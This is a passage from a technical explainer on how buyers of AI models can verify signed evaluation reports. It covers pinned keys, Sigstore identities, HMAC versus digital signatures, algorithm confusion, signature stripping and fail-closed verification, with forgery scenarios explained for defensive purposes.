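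| Anchor | What the buyer stores | How someone could sign as Harbor Lab |
|---|---|---|
| Full key | pk_H | Steal sk_H |
| Fingerprint | The digest of pk_H | Steal sk_H |
| Root and name | The authority's key and Harbor Lab's name | Steal sk_H, or get the authority to certify another key in that name |
| Sigstore identity | Sigstore's root, the account and its provider | Take over the account, or compromise the provider or the authority |

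People recognise an identity more easily than a key, but relying on one adds parties that an attacker could compromise. Okafor and colleagues describe attackers who steal a signer's login, compromise the identity provider or tamper with the signing software. The resulting signatures pass verification because they carry the expected identity. Their remedy, DiVerify, requires claims from several independent providers and separate evidence that nobody has altered the signing software. In their tests, signing took less than 400 milliseconds.

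### Why a root does not name a signer

A root's certificates may cover thousands of signers, and Sigstore's public authority issues a certificate to anyone who can log in. The developer of Model M can log in under its own name, sign the report of 99.0% and attach a genuine certificate. If the buyer's software checks only that the certificate comes from Sigstore's root, it will accept the report. The signature justifies only the conclusion that the developer says 99.0%, but if the software displays the words "Harbor Lab" from the file next to "signature valid", the buyer will be misled into thinking that Harbor Lab signed the report.

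NVIDIA's *Artifact Verification*, the documentation for the tool AICR, warns about a similar misunderstanding. AICR produces and checks configurations for computing clusters, together with signed evidence from tests of them. Users of an organisation's private copy of Sigstore can pass that copy's root to AICR with the option `--trust-root`. AICR adds this root to the public one it already trusts and accepts certificates from either, which widens the set of possible signers. Users might instead expect AICR to accept only files that their own organisation signed.

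To restrict who may sign, the user must also give an expected identity, using `--require-creator` for configurations. For test evidence, users set the identity provider with `--expected-issuer` and the identity with `--expected-identity-regexp`.

The last of these takes a pattern, which users have to write carefully. NVIDIA's example fixes the start and end of the identity, spells out the organisation, the code repository and the automated process that signs, and lets only the code version vary. A pattern that matched `harborlab.example` anywhere in an identity would also match `reports@harborlab.example.attacker.net`.

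NVIDIA also accepts test evidence from outsiders, but counts results only from signers on an allowlist, which its documentation calls the trust root. An outsider submits a file that identifies the signer and the evidence, and proposes an entry for the list if the signer is new. The maintainers review the submission, and an automated check compares the signer named in the file with the list. This check does not verify a signature, so a file that falsely named a listed signer would pass it. NVIDIA's software would reject the false claim later, when it verifies the signature and compares the certificate with the claimed signer before counting any results.

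When a signer's identity is verified but the signer is not on the list, NVIDIA records the result as reported and does not count it as corroboration. A buyer of AI models could treat unfamiliar evaluators the same way, since valid signatures from an unknown laboratory still show that several reports came from the same account or key.

### Name, algorithm and purpose

A pinned key needs some information attached to it. The buyer's entry for Harbor Lab might look like this:

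```
{"signer": "Harbor Lab", "algorithm": "Ed25519",
 "public_key": "pk_H", "purpose": "evaluation reports"}
```

The name matters once the buyer trusts more than one signer. CorvidLabs' *Signing & identity* documents attest, a tool for signing code reviews that is different from the Go package of the same name. Each signed record includes its own public key, which the tool's basic check uses. Users can also add a `trustedKeys` rule, which is a general list of acceptable keys, and a `signerPinning` rule, which assigns one key to each reviewer.

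Suppose the buyer trusts both Harbor Lab and Quill Testing and puts both keys in a general list. Quill Testing writes a report, enters "Harbor Lab" as the signer and signs with its own key. The signature is valid and the key is on the list, so the software accepts the report as Harbor Lab's. If the buyer has pinned pk_H to the name "Harbor Lab", the software rejects it.

Each rule has gaps on its own. `trustedKeys` lets unsigned records through unless the user also sets `requireSignature`. `signerPinning` applies only to the reviewers it lists, so a forger could avoid it by using a new name such as "Harbor Laboratory". The tool's separate list of allowed reviewers closes this gap. In general, a verifier should reject any name for which it has no key.

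Any such list is only as trustworthy as the process for adding keys to it. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* describes verifiers that keep a local registry of pinned keys for the operators of AI agents. The registry offers no protection in an open system where attackers can register themselves, because the verifier cannot distinguish them from legitimate operators.

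The buyer fixes the algorithm so that a forger cannot choose one that makes forgery easier. Some libraries for login tokens used to read the algorithm from the token. An attacker could change that field from a public-key signature to a MAC, and the library would then use the public key as if it were the shared secret. Since everyone knows the public key, anyone could make a token that passed. In Chueayen's draft, the version number determines the algorithm. A verifier must reject a version it does not support and must not guess the algorithm from the signature's length or contents.

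The purpose limits which statements signed with the key count as Harbor Lab's. Lampson and colleagues allow "speaks for" to be restricted to certain statements, such as those about one file. A buyer might accept that pk_H speaks for Harbor Lab on evaluation reports and nothing else. Someone who stole sk_H could then forge reports but could not get the buyer to install false software in Harbor Lab's name. Housley and colleagues also note that constraints on an anchor key limit what a thief can do with it. They warn that relying on the wrong public key can be as harmful as the theft of the right private key.

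Writing "evaluation reports" in a settings file has no effect unless the software enforces that restriction. *Trust Anchor Management Requirements* (Reddy and Wallace, 2010) describes checking the signature and enforcing the anchor's constraints as two parts of the same job. For the buyer's software to enforce the constraint, Harbor Lab needs to include the document type in the signed bytes. Otherwise the software might accept a sample report that Harbor Lab signed to test its own systems.

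### When a second key fits the same signature

With a pinned key, the verifier checks whether a signature fits a key it has already chosen. It would be much less safe for the verifier to search for a key that fits the signature and treat that key's owner as the signer. A forger may have constructed the key using the kind of key substitution that Chevalier and Kourjieh studied, also called duplicate-signature key selection.

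RSA is one scheme that allows this. An RSA public key consists of a number N, the product of two secret primes, and an exponent e. Leaving out some formatting that real systems add, a signature s is valid for a digest h if s^e, divided by N, leaves the remainder h. Here is an example with very small numbers, in which the digest is 18 and Harbor Lab's signature is 2:

```
Harbor Lab:      N = 407  = 11 × 37,   e = 17
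                 2^17  mod 407  = 18

Quill Testing:   N = 1537 = 29 × 53,   e = 347
                 2^347 mod 1537 = 18
```

Quill Testing took the signature and the digest, chose its own primes, and solved for an exponent that maps the signature to the digest. It did not need Harbor Lab's private key or the factors of 407. With keys of realistic size, solving for the exponent is normally infeasible, but Quill Testing can make it easy by choosing each prime p so that p − 1 has only small factors. Because it knows its own primes, it can also compute the private key for its new public key.

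In August 2015, the engineer Andrew Ayer reported that this attack worked against the draft protocol of Let's Encrypt, a free certification authority that had not yet opened to the public. Let's Encrypt sent applicants a challenge to test whether they controlled an internet domain. In one version of the test, applicants signed the challenge with their account key and published the signature in the domain's public records. An attacker could copy a signature that the real owner had published earlier and construct a key that made it a valid signature on the attacker's own challenge. Let's Encrypt would then have given the attacker a certificate for the owner's domain. The designers changed the test so that applicants published a value computed from the challenge and the account key, which nobody with a different key can match.

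A buyer who has pinned pk_H is safe from this attack on Harbor Lab's name, because Verify uses pk_H whatever other keys exist. A small risk remains if the buyer later pins a new key for Quill Testing that Quill Testing constructed to fit Harbor Lab's old signature, because the same report would then pass under both keys. Comparing the signer's name in the signed bytes with the name attached to the key prevents this, since the report names Harbor Lab. Ed25519 also makes the attack much harder, because the hash in its equation covers the public key.

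### Getting the key out of band

Everything so far depends on the buyer having the right key. Chueayen suggests getting it from a published web address, a company's own configuration or a trust list. The channel must be out of band, meaning that the party supplying the report doesn't control it. If the developer of Model M supplies the report, a key on Harbor Lab's website meets this condition, but a link to "Harbor Lab's key" on the developer's own website does not, even though it is separate from the report.

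| Where the buyer gets the key | What a forger would have to do |
|---|---|
| A meeting or call with Harbor Lab staff the buyer already knows | Impersonate them convincingly |
| The contract for the evaluation | Replace the key in the contract before both sides sign |
| Harbor Lab's website | Take over the website or its domain |
| A list that comes with the verification software | Compromise the software or its supplier |
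| A public keyserver that does not check names | Upload a key under Harbor Lab's name |
| The first report the buyer receives | Supply that report |

Shirey notes that web browsers come with a file of trusted certificates, which users can add to or delete from. This is convenient for users, but it means the browser's supplier decides whom they trust at first.

The last row of the table is trust on first use. The verifier accepts and stores the key embedded in each signer's first report, then requires the same key from then on. SSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, commonly works this way. If Harbor Lab's first report is genuine, the buyer can detect every later forgery made with a different key. But if the first report is the developer's forgery, the software pins pk_F under Harbor Lab's name and then rejects Harbor Lab's real reports. The buyer can therefore tell that a series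 of reports comes from the same signer, but not who that signer is. Trust on first use suits a buyer who has received many reports from Harbor Lab over the years much better than one who needs a single report. A cautious buyer can start this way and confirm the key's fingerprint by phone before acting on a result.

Public keyservers have a poor record as a source of keys. PyPI, the main public collection of packages for the Python programming language, long let developers upload signatures made with PGP, an older signing system, but users had to find the matching public keys themselves. *Removing PGP from PyPI* (Stufft, 2023) reports an audit of about 50,000 signatures from the previous three years, made with 1,069 different keys. About 30% of the keys were not on the major public keyservers. Nearly half of the rest failed a further check, for example because they had expired or had no valid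 link to an identity.

That left only 36% of the keys, or about 385, that a user could meaningfully verify. Even this figure is generous, because it counts every unexpired key with valid identity information, and users would still have had to decide whether that identity belonged to the package's real developer. Stufft calculates that even if those keys had made all the signatures, they would have covered only 0.3% of the files uploaded in that period. The audit shows that a service can collect valid-looking signatures for years while most of the keys behind them are of little use to anyone checking. It did not look for forgeries.

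PyPI stopped accepting new PGP signatures in May 2023. In the forum discussion *GPG Signature support removed from PyPI*, a contributor pointed out that projects could still publish signatures on their own sites. OpenStack, a large group of software projects, was already doing this. Its users already had to do some work out of band to trust the keys, so fetching the signatures from another site added little work.

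In a message that appears in Obenour (2026), *Best practices for signature verification*, Simon Josefsson said that newer tools have not made distributing keys any easier. He argued that PGP's problems with keys are so visible because its users at least try to solve them, while people have given up on solving them in most other signing tools.

Sigstore avoids the problem by replacing long-term keys with identities. LWN, a news site that covers free software, reports that PyPI has adopted it. Developers can now upload signed attestations with their packages, and PyPI must reject the upload if any attestation fails verification. The identity in an attestation is typically the automated process that published the package from the project's code repository. LWN lists reliance on a handful of identity providers as a disadvantage. Users no longer have to search for a key, but they still need to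 learn which repository belongs to the project from a source other than the package.

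## What does a shared secret prove, and to whom?

A buyer who deals directly with Harbor Lab can check its reports without a public key. The two agree on a secret value, k, and tell nobody else. Harbor Lab computes a message authentication code (MAC), also called a tag, from the report and k, and the buyer checks it with the same k. A valid tag shows the buyer that someone who knows k computed it for exactly these bytes. It shows an outsider much less, because the buyer also knows k and could have computed the tag.

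### How HMAC works

The usual kind of MAC is HMAC, which builds a tag from an ordinary hash function. Krawczyk, Bellare and Canetti (1997), in *HMAC*, define it as follows:

```
HMAC(k, m) = H( (k0 ⊕ opad) || H( (k0 ⊕ ipad) || m ) )
```

H is the hash function, m is the message, and || joins two strings of bytes. The symbol ⊕ is exclusive-or, which compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. Hash functions such as SHA-256 process their input in blocks, and k0 is the secret padded with zeros to the length of one block. The inner pad, ipad, is the byte 0x36 repeated to fill a block, and the outer pad, opad, is the byte 0x5C repeated the same way. Both pads are public, and they make the two hash computations start from different values even though both use the same secret.

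Suppose k is 32 random bytes and H is SHA-256, which has blocks of 64 bytes. Harbor Lab's software computes the tag for the 66-byte report like this:

1. Add 32 zero bytes to k, giving the 64 bytes of k0.
2. Combine k0 with ipad and put the report after the result, giving 130 bytes.
3. Hash those bytes, giving an inner digest of 32 bytes.
4. Combine k0 with opad and put the inner digest after the result, giving 96 bytes.
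5. Hash those bytes, giving the 32-byte tag t.

Putting the secret in front of the report and hashing once is unsafe with SHA-256, though it would be simpler. The digest is the function's whole internal state after the last block, so someone who has it can continue the computation. They could add text to the end of the message and get a valid tag for the longer version without knowing k. The second hash in HMAC prevents this attack, as Sönmez Turan and Brandão (2024) explain in *Keyed-Hash Message Authentication Code (HMAC)*, a draft from NIST, the US standards institute.

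Harbor Lab adds t to the file as it would add a signature. The buyer's software computes the tag again from the canonical bytes and compares the two. Writing m_93 for the bytes of the true report and m_99 for the altered ones:

```
HMAC(k, m_93) = t      the buyer accepts the true report
HMAC(k, m_99) ≠ t      the buyer rejects the altered report
```

The developer of Model M can make up a new secret and compute a tag with it, but the buyer's software uses k, so the tag will not match. Without k, the developer can only guess the tag, and each guess has one chance in 2^256 of being right.

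Some systems shorten their tags to save space, which makes the tags easier to guess. If a tag has λ bits and a forger can try 2^a different tags, the chance of success is 2^(a−λ). Sönmez Turan and Brandão give the example of a 64-bit tag in a system that tolerates a forgery chance of one in 2^40, or about one in a trillion. Such a system must stop using the key after 2^24 (nearly 17 million) failed checks. A buyer who receives a few reports a month would notice the attack long before that.

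### The secret as trust anchor

Software that checks a signature can take the public key from the report itself, but then a passing check doesn't show who signed the report. HMAC prevents this because the check requires the secret, k, which Harbor Lab cannot put in the report without revealing it to every reader. According to NIST's *Message Authentication Codes*, the originator and the intended receivers must establish the secret between them. The buyer therefore holds k before the report arrives, so k is a trust anchor, like a pinned public key.

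A secret is harder to deliver than a public key because the channel has to keep it confidential as well as show that it came from Harbor Lab. Harbor Lab can safely print pk_H in a contract that the developer also reads, because the developer cannot sign with it, but if Harbor Lab printed k there, the developer could forge reports. Confirming the source matters too, because a buyer who agreed on a secret with someone impersonating Harbor Lab would accept all of the impostor's reports.

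### What an outsider can conclude

The buyer attributes the report by elimination. Only the buyer and Harbor Lab know k, and the buyer did not compute this tag, so Harbor Lab did. An outsider cannot do the same, because they cannot rule out the buyer.

Suppose the buyer's contract with the developer provides for a refund if the refusal rate is below 90%. The buyer takes Harbor Lab's report, changes 930 to 880 and 93 to 88, and computes a new tag with k. Harbor Lab would have computed the same tag for those bytes. If the buyer shows the file to a court and Harbor Lab denies having written it, the tag cannot show whether Harbor Lab did. Harbor Lab could equally deny a report that it did write. The court would also need k to check the tag, and could then make tags itself.

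Sönmez Turan and Brandão write that the assurance a MAC provides is "not transferable to third parties". A digital signature can provide transferable assurance, which cryptographers call non-repudiation. NIST's glossary entry *non-repudiation* collects several definitions. Under the one from the US standard for digital signatures, a third party can verify a message's integrity and that it came from the specific entity that holds the private key. Some of the others also require proof that the message was delivered, which a signature on a report does not provide.

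If Harbor Lab signs with sk_H, the court can check the report with pk_H, and the buyer cannot have forged it. The court still has to get pk_H from a source it trusts. Even then, Harbor Lab could argue that someone stole its private key. IEEE's *Non-repudiation* therefore treats non-repudiation as evidence rather than an absolute guarantee.

The problem grows with the number of parties who hold the secret. If n parties share the secret k, a valid tag shows an outsider only that one of the n made it. A holder can exclude itself, which leaves n − 1 candidates. Suppose Harbor Lab gives the same secret to 50 buyers so they can check its reports. Each buyer can then forge a report that the other 49 will accept as Harbor Lab's, and the secret could be stolen from any of the 51 holders. Harbor Lab could agree on a separate secret with each buyer, but it would then have to manage 50 secrets and compute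 50 tags for every report. With digital signatures, it needs only one private key and one signature per report, however many buyers there are.

Elimination can mislead even a buyer who shares k only with Harbor Lab. If the buyer also uses k to tag files that it sends to Harbor Lab, someone could intercept one of those files and send it back. The tag would be valid, and the buyer's software might treat the file as Harbor Lab's. Including the sender's name in the tagged bytes and checking it prevents this.

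### Two systems that moved away from HMAC

Two recent systems for AI records started with HMAC and switched to signatures. One is prism, a tool that uses an AI model to check work, including citations. For each check, it writes a receipt that records the verdict, the model that reached it, and digests of the work and the prompts.

According to prism's *Receipts & signing*, versions up to 0.3 protected receipts with HMAC. This was adequate when the same process wrote and read them, but another tool could not confirm a verdict without holding prism's secret. Version 0.4 made Ed25519 the default, so prism now signs with a private key, and other tools check the receipt with a public key that their users supply.

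The prism documentation describes the benefit of the change as "third-party verifiability, not stronger anti-forgery". An attacker who can run programs as the operator and read the private key from the disk can forge receipts, just as an attacker who could read the HMAC secret could before. For real protection against tampering, the documentation recommends keeping the key in a hardware security module, a device that signs without releasing the key, and recording receipts in a transparency log.

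This is accurate for the signing machine, but it understates the change for users who run several tools. Under the old scheme, every tool that checked receipts needed the secret, so an attacker could have stolen it from any of them. If a tool holds only the public key, an attacker who breaks into it gets nothing that helps forge receipts.

Old HMAC receipts still pass verification if the operator keeps the old secret. Outsiders still cannot check them, and anyone else who has the secret could presumably forge a receipt in the old format. Operators who switch therefore need to protect the old secret for as long as their software accepts it.

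The other system is AIREP, a protocol for recording individual decisions by AI systems. Abak (2026) reports in *AIREP* that version 0.1 accepted HMAC at one of its assurance levels, while version 0.2 requires Ed25519. The requirement changed because the protocol is meant to let a third party recompute the cryptographic links in a record. A third party can't recompute an HMAC tag without the secret key, which would also let them forge one. Records in the old format stay under the old rules, and nobody may relabel them as version 0.2.

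### Guessable secrets

The protection that HMAC offers depends on k being unpredictable. A forger who has one genuine report and its tag can test guesses at k without contacting Harbor Lab or the buyer:

1. Take the report's canonical bytes m_93 and the tag t from the file.
2. Guess a secret g.
3. Compute HMAC(g, m_93).
4. If the result equals t, g is almost certainly the secret. Otherwise, try another guess.

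No failed attempt appears in anyone's records, and nobody can lock the forger out after too many tries. If the forger can test a billion guesses a second, the time to try every possibility depends on how Harbor Lab and the buyer chose the secret:

| How they chose the secret | Possible values | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| From a list of 10 million common passwords | 10^7 | 0.01 seconds |
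| Eight random lowercase letters | 26^8, about 2.1 × 10^11 | 3.5 minutes |
| Eight random characters from a keyboard with 95 symbols | 95^8, about 6.6 × 10^15 | 77 days |
| 128 random bits | 2^128, about 3.4 × 10^38 | About 10^22 years |

On average, the forger succeeds in half that time. The forger doesn't need specialized equipment. Tom's Hardware's *Tests show $30,000 AI GPUs are terrible password crackers* reports that Nvidia's RTX 5090, a gaming graphics card, outperformed much more expensive AI chips at password cracking, a similar task.

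Sönmez Turan and Brandão require a key of at least 128 bits, but a key that long can still be easy to guess. For example, "supersecretkey12" is 16 characters, or exactly 128 bits, and a forger would try it early. The draft therefore also requires a key strength, a measure of how hard the key is to guess, that suits the data. *JSON Web Token Best Current Practices* (Sheffer, 2020), also known as RFC 8725, is the internet standards body's advice on a common format for login tokens. It forbids using a password that people can remember as an HMAC key directly.

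Programmers who let AI models write their code may end up with a guessable secret they didn't choose. *Security issues in vibe coded web apps analyzed*, by the security company Invicti, reports that 1,182 of about 20,000 web applications generated by language models, or about 6%, contained the value "supersecretkey", and that several models produced it. The count does not measure how many applications used the value to protect anything important, but a forger can easily try it.

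Models also leave patterns in passwords that look random. GitGuardian's *The bot fingerprint* presents statistical models of the passwords that different language models produce. Using a deliberately conservative method, it classifies 28,000 of the 34 million passwords that appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub between November 2025 and March 2026, less than 0.1%, as generated by a language model. A forger could use similar statistics to decide which guesses to try first, so Harbor Lab should get its secret from a cryptographic random number generator, not a chatbot.

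### Secrets that other people already have

A long random secret gives no protection once it is public. ASP.NET, Microsoft's framework for building websites, stores information about a page in a hidden field that the visitor's browser sends back to the server. The server protects this field with a MAC computed with a secret called the ValidationKey. Some developers copied their keys from public documentation or code repositories instead of generating new ones.

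Microsoft's *Code injection attacks using publicly disclosed ASP.NET machine keys* (2025) identified more than 3,000 such keys. In December 2024, an unidentified attacker used one to compute a valid MAC for malicious data. The target server accepted the data and ran the attacker's code, which installed a tool for controlling the machine. The figure counts keys, not vulnerable websites, and Microsoft described the attacks it had seen as limited. But it considered disclosed keys potentially more dangerous than the stolen keys that criminals often sell, because disclosed keys are available in several repositories and developers may have put them into their software unchanged.

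Microsoft removed sample keys from some of its documentation and published digests of the known keys so that administrators could check whether they were using one. It also warned that replacing a key does not remove anything an attacker has already installed. Leaving a sample key in use is also an easy mistake to make with evaluation reports. If a signing tool's instructions include a sample secret and Harbor Lab doesn't replace it, anyone who has read the instructions can forge its reports.

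Publishing a shared secret's digest can also be equivalent to publishing the secret itself. People routinely publish the digest of a public key as a fingerprint, and might do the same with a shared secret to confirm that both sides have the same one. But HMAC hashes any secret longer than one block and uses the digest in its place. As Sönmez Turan and Brandão point out, the long secret and its digest are equivalent keys, which give the same tag for every message. If HMAC and the fingerprint both use SHA-256, publishing the fingerprint of a 100-byte secret therefore gives everyone a working key. If the secret is short and guessable, a published digest lets a forger test guesses without having a report.

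### One secret for several jobs

Suppose Harbor Lab's website confirms any message a developer uploads by returning it with an HMAC tag, computed with the same secret k that the lab uses for reports. The developer of Model M uploads the canonical bytes of the false 99.0% report, m_99, and receives the tag HMAC(k, m_99). The developer attaches the tag to the report, and the buyer's software accepts it, although nobody has stolen or guessed k.

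Sönmez Turan and Brandão forbid using an HMAC key for anything else if it is used for message authentication. For login tokens, Sheffer recommends rules that prevent software from accepting one kind of token as another, such as requiring a different key or an explicit type for each kind. Harbor Lab could do both by using one secret for reports and another for confirmations, and by including the words "evaluation report" in the tagged bytes. Separate secrets also limit the damage if one of them leaks.

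### Algorithm confusion

A buyer who works with several evaluators may accept signatures from some and HMAC tags from others. This creates an opportunity for a forger if the software lets the report determine which kind of check to run. Suppose the buyer's software stores one key for each evaluator and works like this:

```
key = stored_keys["Harbor Lab"]                    (this is pk_H)
if report.algorithm is "Ed25519":  accept if Verify(key, m, s) = true
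if report.algorithm is "HMAC":     accept if HMAC(key, m) = s
```

Harbor Lab signs with Ed25519, and the buyer has correctly pinned pk_H. The developer can still forge a report:

1. Change the result to 99.0% and the algorithm field to "HMAC".
2. Copy pk_H from Harbor Lab's website.
3. Put the report into canonical form, giving the bytes m.
4. Compute HMAC(pk_H, m) and put the result in the signature field.

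The buyer's software finds "HMAC" in the algorithm field, loads pk_H and uses it as the secret. It computes the same tag as the developer and accepts the report. HMAC is secure only if its key is secret, and pk_H is public, so the attack works without breaking either Ed25519 or HMAC. Checking the key's length would not help, because an Ed25519 public key has 32 bytes, which is also a normal length for an HMAC secret. The developer must encode the public key the same way as the buyer's software, but there are only a few common encodings to try.

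Sheffer describes the same attack on login tokens signed with RSA. In a cruder version, the attacker changed the algorithm field to "none", and some libraries accepted the token without checking the signature. Sheffer, Hardt and Jones (2026) report in *JSON Web Token Best Current Practices*, a draft replacement for the 2020 document, that attackers got past some filters that blocked "none" by writing "noNE".

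The remedy in RFC 8725 is that the verifier fixes the algorithm. A library has to let the programmer specify which algorithms to accept, and must not use any others. That rule would not save this buyer, who has good reason to accept both Ed25519 and HMAC. A further rule does: each key must be used with exactly one algorithm, and the software must check this whenever it uses the key. The buyer's entry for Harbor Lab then contains pk_H together with "Ed25519", and the software never passes pk_H to HMAC, whatever the report contains:

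```
entry = stored_keys["Harbor Lab"]                  (pk_H, Ed25519)
if report.algorithm is not entry.algorithm:  reject
accept if Verify(entry.key, m, s) = true
```

The 2026 draft makes the rule more specific by requiring the recipient to determine which algorithms it permits for each issuer, and the library to compare the token's algorithm with the key's. Sheffer and colleagues advise programmers to list the permitted values rather than the forbidden ones, since nobody can anticipate every spelling an attacker might try. They prefer the label "Ed25519" to the older "EdDSA", which does not fully specify the algorithm.

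Abak explains that in version 0.2 of AIREP, the verifier takes both the algorithm and the public key from its own configuration. A record may contain an algorithm label, but only for information. If the label differs from the configured algorithm, the verifier may issue a warning, but it does not try another algorithm.

### When a shared secret is the better choice

A shared secret suits parties who don't need to prove anything to outsiders. Suppose one step in the buyer's pipeline checks the signature on Harbor Lab's report with pk_H and writes the refusal rate to a short record, and a second step, the release gate, reads that record. The buyer can generate a random secret, give it to both steps, and have the first step tag the record with HMAC. If another job on the same server edited the record without the secret, the gate's tag check would fail.

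It does not matter here that the gate could forge a tag. Both steps belong to the buyer, so nobody would dispute which one made the tag, and an attacker who controls the gate can let the release through without forging anything. The buyer should still keep the original report and Harbor Lab's signature in case a regulator later asks for evidence. It should also keep the secret off any machine that runs Model M or other untrusted code.

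HMAC is fast because Krawczyk and colleagues aimed to preserve the speed of the hash function it uses. Speed hardly matters for a few reports a month, but it might for a system that tags millions of individual model responses. HMAC with a random 256-bit secret also has no publicly known weakness to quantum computers comparable to Ed25519's.

How long the tag has to last also matters. Krawczyk and colleagues argue that breaking an authentication scheme does no harm to information authenticated in the past. That holds for the pipeline, where the gate checks the tag within minutes and doesn't use it again, but not for an archived report that someone first checks ten years later. By then, a forger could have broken the scheme and replaced both the report and the tag.

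An evaluator may prefer a proof the recipient cannot pass on. If Harbor Lab shows the developer a draft before publication and tags it using a secret only the two of them know, the developer can be sure the draft is genuine. The developer could still leak the draft, but could not use the tag to prove to a buyer that Harbor Lab wrote it.

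## What should a verifier do when no trust anchor is supplied?

If the buyer's software has neither a pinned key nor a shared secret for the signer, it should refuse to report success, even though the report may be genuine. The software can still check the signature with the key in the file, but the developer's re-signed report of 99.0% would also pass that check. Rejecting a report when a check cannot be carried out is called failing closed, as opposed to failing open, which means accepting it anyway.

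### Why refusing is the better default

The rule comes from a 1975 tutorial on computer security, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, in which Saltzer and Schroeder call it "fail-safe defaults" and credit the idea to E. Glaser in 1965. A system should deny access by default and define the conditions for granting it, instead of allowing access by default and listing exceptions. Saltzer and Schroeder argue that a faulty system that requires explicit permission tends to refuse someone it should admit, which people soon notice, whereas one that lists exclusions tends to admit someone it should refuse, which may go unnoticed in normal use.

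The same difference applies to evaluation reports. Suppose the buyer's software rejects Harbor Lab's genuine report because it has no key for Harbor Lab. The release stops, and someone calls the lab, pins pk_H and runs the check again. The report passes, and so will later ones signed with the same key. If the software instead accepts the forged report, the log looks the same as for a genuine one, so nobody has a reason to recheck it.

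Refusing has a cost, though, and most reports are probably genuine. Let p be the chance that a report is forged, F the cost of acting on a forgery, and D the cost of the delay while someone gets the key. If the buyer expects N reports from Harbor Lab, the comparison is roughly:

```
failing open     costs  N × p × F  on average
failing closed   costs  D          once
```

Suppose one report in 1,000 is forged. For a single report, failing closed is better only if accepting a forgery does more than 1,000 times as much harm as the delay. If one delay covers 50 reports, 20 times is enough. A phone call to a laboratory might take an hour, and deploying a model that the true report would have ruled out could easily do more harm than losing 20 hours of work. The chance of forgery also depends on the buyer's choice, since a developer who learns that the software accepts unknown keys has more reason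 to forge a report.

Massacci, in *Is ‘deny access’ a valid ‘fail-safe default’ principle*, objects that refusing is safe only if it leaves the system in a safe state. Saltzer and Schroeder were writing about access to information, where a refused user keeps whatever access they had before. In software that controls machines, refusing can be unsafe. Massacci's example is the Ethiopian Airlines crash of March 2019, in which the stall software blocked the pilots' attempts to override it.

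If the verifier rejects an evaluation report, the buyer usually keeps using its current model. That is safe enough unless the new version fixes a dangerous fault in the current one. In that case, a named person can approve the release and record the reason. Letting the software accept unattributed reports in emergencies would be worse, because it would also accept forged ones.

### Why Cosign made the signer's identity compulsory

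Cosign is the tool that signs and checks files using Sigstore's login identities. Early versions let users check a signature without specifying whose it should be, and so accepted any signer. Sigstore wrote in a blog post that users would treat a signature from evil@hacker.com the same as one of their own.

The GitHub discussion *If --cert-email is provided, --cert-oidc-provider should be required (verification)* led to a change, but it began with a narrower problem. A developer pointed out that some users specified an expected email address but not the identity provider that should have confirmed it. The certificate records only that someone logged in through a particular provider, so the user has to decide which providers to trust.

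Another participant had assumed that Sigstore vetted its providers well enough for the address to suffice, and wanted people to be able to identify a signer by an email address or GitHub username alone. The replies conceded that this was correct at the time, but warned that a provider might have a bug, or that Sigstore might later add a provider that did not check who owned an address. Requiring both values early would avoid a vulnerability or a more disruptive change later. A later comment gives the broader reason for requiring an identity at all. Without one, users learn only that some valid signature exists.

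Sigstore's *Cosign 2.0 Released!* announced that users now had to supply both `--certificate-identity` and `--certificate-oidc-issuer` to check an identity-based signature. It compares supplying these values to choosing a public key, and lists the new requirement among the changes that would break existing scripts. Users can still turn off some other checks, but the options have names like `--insecure-ignore-tlog`, which skips the check that a signature appears in the public log. Anyone reading a script that uses such an option can see that its author weakened the verification.

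Requiring users to supply the signer's identity helps only if they can find out what to enter. Sigstore's *The Importance of Verification* advises software projects to publish this identity somewhere easy to find that only trusted people can change. Its example is the Python Software Foundation, which publishes a table with the release manager's email address and identity provider for each signed version of Python. An evaluator could publish a similar page for its reports.

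### Signature stripping and other ways to lower the requirement

A requirement protects the buyer only if nothing in the report can weaken it. Suppose the buyer's software rejects reports with invalid signatures but accepts unsigned ones, because some evaluators do not sign their reports yet. The developer of Model M changes 93.0% to 99.0% and deletes Harbor Lab's signature. The software then accepts the file as an ordinary unsigned report. This attack, called signature stripping, is even easier than re-signing because it needs no key.

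To prevent this, the buyer has to record in its own configuration that Harbor Lab signs its reports. The software then rejects any unsigned report from Harbor Lab, whatever else the file contains.

Cosign had a more complicated failure after it made identities compulsory. Docker's *GHSA-fx35-mq7g-6g98* describes a flaw in how Cosign read an older type of bundle, a file that carries a signature and a certificate. An attacker could put a bare public key in the certificate field. When Cosign failed to read the field as a certificate, it loaded it as a key without warning and skipped the certificate checks, including the comparison with the identity the user had specified. The attacker could therefore sign with any key, and Cosign would print "Verified OK".

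The attacker's key even replaced one that the user had supplied with `--key`, much as a certificate in the document overrode the configured one in xml-crypto's CVE-2024-32962. Cosign versions 3.1.3 and 2.6.5 fix the flaw, which did not affect container images or the newer bundle format. The underlying mistake was trying a second interpretation of a field after the first had failed. A verifier should stop when it cannot read a field as the type it expects.

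A report can safely contain information that makes the check stricter. *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026) specifies receipts for answers from AI models that run in a protected area of a processor. Each receipt has a `security_mode` field set to either "production" or "evaluation" (a test or demonstration set-up). A verifier used for production decisions must reject receipts marked "evaluation", but must not treat "production" as evidence of security, because the software that produces the receipt also fills in this field. A program therefore gains nothing by falsely writing "production", but it can write "evaluation" to keep its test receipts out of real decisions.

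### A verifier with four outcomes

The following function takes the expected signer and the list of anchors from the buyer's configuration, and only the report from the supplier.

```
check(file, expected_signer, anchors):
    report = parse(file)
    if parsing fails:                            return INVALID
    if report has no signature:                  return UNSIGNED
    if expected_signer is empty
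       or anchors has no entry for it:           return NO_ANCHOR

    anchor = anchors[expected_signer]
    if report.signer is not expected_signer:     return INVALID
    m = canonical bytes of report without its signature
    if signature_ok(anchor.algorithm, anchor.key,
                    m, report.signature) = true: return VERIFIED
    return INVALID

exit codes:  VERIFIED 0   INVALID 10   UNSIGNED 11   NO_ANCHOR 12
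```

The function `signature_ok` runs Verify if the anchor is a public key, or recomputes the HMAC tag if it is a shared secret. INVALID means that the file is not a valid report from the expected signer, so a genuine report by Quill Testing gets this result when the buyer expects one from Harbor Lab. The test for an empty name matters because a missing setting in a pipeline often becomes an empty string, which carelessly written software might treat as "any signer".

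An exit code is the number a program returns when it finishes. By convention, zero means success, and a pipeline normally stops at any other value. The codes for the three unsuccessful outcomes start at 10 because low numbers often have other meanings. For example, Python returns 1 when a program crashes.

Here are the results for four versions of Harbor Lab's report, with and without its public key:

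| Report | With pk_H pinned | With no anchor |
|---|---|---|
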